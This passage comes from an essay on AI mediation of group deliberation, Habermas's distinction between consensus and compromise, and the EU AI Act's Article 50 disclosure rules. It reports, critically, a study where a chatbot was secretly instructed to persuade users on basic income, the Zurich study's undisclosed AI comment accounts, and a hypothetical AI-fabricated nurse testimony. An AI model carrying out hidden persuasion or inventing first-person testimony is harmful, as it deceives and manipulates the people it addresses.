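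In a typical session, about five people each privately write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view. Another model predicts how much each member would like each draft, and the software combines these predictions as if they were votes. The members see the leading statement, write criticisms of it and receive a revised version, which they can again endorse or reject.

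The research involved 5,734 people. When the system competed with participants acting as mediators, people preferred its statement 56% of the time. They rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave weight to minority objections while still following the majority. The main results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population.

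The comparison with human mediators is modest evidence, since they weren't professionals and a professional would have been able to talk to the group. The researchers acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it. If most of a group believes something false, the statement may well express that belief clearly and fairly. A minority may also be too small to affect a statement, even when the consequences fall mainly on its members.

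In 2026 Tessler and colleagues returned to the subject in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's observation that broad participation, thoughtful discussion and political equality tend to conflict. A citizens' assembly allows thorough discussion but has few members, while a referendum is open to everyone but requires little thought. Tessler and colleagues hope that AI mediators could let many more people deliberate, but they list empirical, technical and theoretical problems to solve first.

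### Agreement and shared reasons

It is less clear whether a group that endorses such a statement has reached an agreement in Habermas's sense. In *Between Facts and Norms*, his main work on law and democracy, he distinguishes consensus from compromise. People who reach a consensus are convinced by the same reasons, whereas the parties to a compromise may accept it for different reasons.

Suppose the statement reads, "On balance, people should be able to vote at sixteen, provided schools prepare them for it." One member endorses it because sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax. Another endorses it because she expects them to vote for her party. A third has no strong opinion but likes the part about schools. All three accept the sentence for different reasons, and the second could hardly offer hers to the others as grounds for changing the law.

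The system selects statements it predicts the members will approve, but their approval doesn't show which of these things has happened. The members don't have to answer one another either. If one of them objects that sixteen-year-olds are easily led, the software adjusts the wording in response, whereas in a conversation the others would have to rebut the objection or give way. In Habermas's discourse, an objection can convince participants who had never considered it, but here they see only how the next draft reflects it.

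This criticism isn't decisive, because the members could be convinced by the reasons a statement contains. Agreement may have risen for that reason, or because people warmed to a well-written text. One could tell the difference by asking each member separately afterwards why they endorsed the statement and whether they would defend it to a neighbour who disagreed. Habermas also accepts compromise in politics wherever no common ground exists, as long as the bargaining is fair. A parish council that needs to agree on the wording of a letter about a bypass may want only a compromise.

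The members can at least adopt the statement knowingly. They know a machine drafted it, they have had a chance to criticise it, and they vote on whether it counts as theirs. If the statement is presented to outsiders as their view, outsiders can question them about it, whereas the Zurich accounts gave people nobody to question.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with some of these differences through the transparency rules in Article 50. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and companies that break them face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

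The rules make different people responsible for different things:

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Let people know they are interacting with an AI system | The provider, who develops the system or puts its name on it | It is obvious from the circumstances |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect its origin | The provider | The system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in |
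| Disclose that text published to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated | The deployer, who uses the system | A human has reviewed the text, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it |

Certain uses in criminal investigations are also exempt. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing more time to add machine-readable marks to output from systems already on the market, without changing the date for the other two duties.

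The first duty would catch a program that chats with people while posing as a person, but it does not require anyone to disclose what the program is for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 Americans used a chatbot platform that the researchers had built. All of them knew it was AI, but the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue against some users' opinions of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

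The secret persuasion had little effect, shifting opinions by 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. Even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics, 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation that touched on basic income. A chatbot that waits for a topic to come up may therefore do little political damage, but its instruction is still hidden from users, so the small effect doesn't justify the method. A separate article of the Act prohibits some manipulative techniques, but only where they distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

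### Accountability in place of disclosure

The exception that matters most to Habermas's theory is in the duty to label public-interest text. If a local newspaper has a model write its report on the council's budget and publishes the result automatically, it must tell readers that a model wrote it. It doesn't have to tell them if an editor reviews the report and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

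The law therefore accepts accountability in place of disclosure. This is defensible for a budget report, which people read for its truth. If the figure for road repairs is wrong, readers know where to complain, and the newspaper can print a correction or face a court. An AI label would add little, and publishers have a reason to avoid one, because disclosing AI use tends to lower trust even when a person has checked the text.

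The substitute is only as good as the review, and the Act doesn't say how thorough the review must be. Most writers in the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues left the AI's draft unchanged, and an editor with thirty reports to approve by six o'clock may do the same. To help companies comply, the Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common label and asked publishers who rely on the exception to keep records, including who was responsible for the text and when it was reviewed and approved. These records help a regulator check that a review took place, but they don't show that the reviewer understood the text.

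The reader also does not learn that the publisher has used the exception. An unlabelled article may have been written by a journalist, generated by a model and carefully checked by an editor, or generated by a model and illegally published without a label, so readers who take a missing label as proof of a human author will sometimes be wrong.

The exception works badly for testimony. If a model writes an opinion piece that begins, "In twenty years as a nurse, I have never seen a winter like this one", and an editor approves it, the editor is responsible for the piece, and publishing it unlabelled does not breach the Act's labelling duty, even if the nurse doesn't exist. Readers would still be relying on somebody having seen those winters, and the editor's responsibility doesn't make that true. The ordinary rules of journalism have to deal with such fabrication, as they did before language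 models.

The Zurich comments show why the exception needs both of its conditions. The researchers reviewed every comment, so they might have claimed to meet the first. But they kept their names from the public, and nobody had taken editorial responsibility for what the accounts posted. It is less certain whether the duty would have covered the comments. That depends on whether a forum comment is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and some comments in the archive hardly seem to qualify, such as a defence of the roast chicken at Costco, an American supermarket chain. The researchers might also have tried to rely on the Act's exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

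Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules can't solve the problem alone, and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility. Their figures partly support this. Readers who saw an AI label on a comment claiming twenty years of nursing experience would know to ignore that claim, but a platform with millions of comments also needs to find the accounts that won't label their machine-generated text.

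### Private messages

Article 50 doesn't require Joan to tell Peter about the chatbot. Her email isn't published and doesn't inform the public, and Peter isn't interacting with an AI system, since Joan read the draft and sent it herself. The rules apply even less to the friend who has a model write a condolence note, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

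The machine-readable mark could in principle appear in private messages, since the developer has to mark generated text whatever the user does with it. But the mark is meant for software, so Peter would need a tool to detect it. Marks in text are also easily lost, and this one might not have survived after Joan cut half the draft and reworded the rest.

The law does cover cases where no person stands between the machine and the reader. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers about lost parcels must choose one designed to make clear that it is an AI, unless that is already obvious. If an employee reads the chatbot's draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, and the duty doesn't apply. Someone who sets a program to answer all their friends and never reads the replies falls between these cases. The friends are interacting with an AI system, so its developer should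 have designed it to tell them. The person who set it up has no duty under Article 50, and if the program gives no notice, the friends can complain only to that person.
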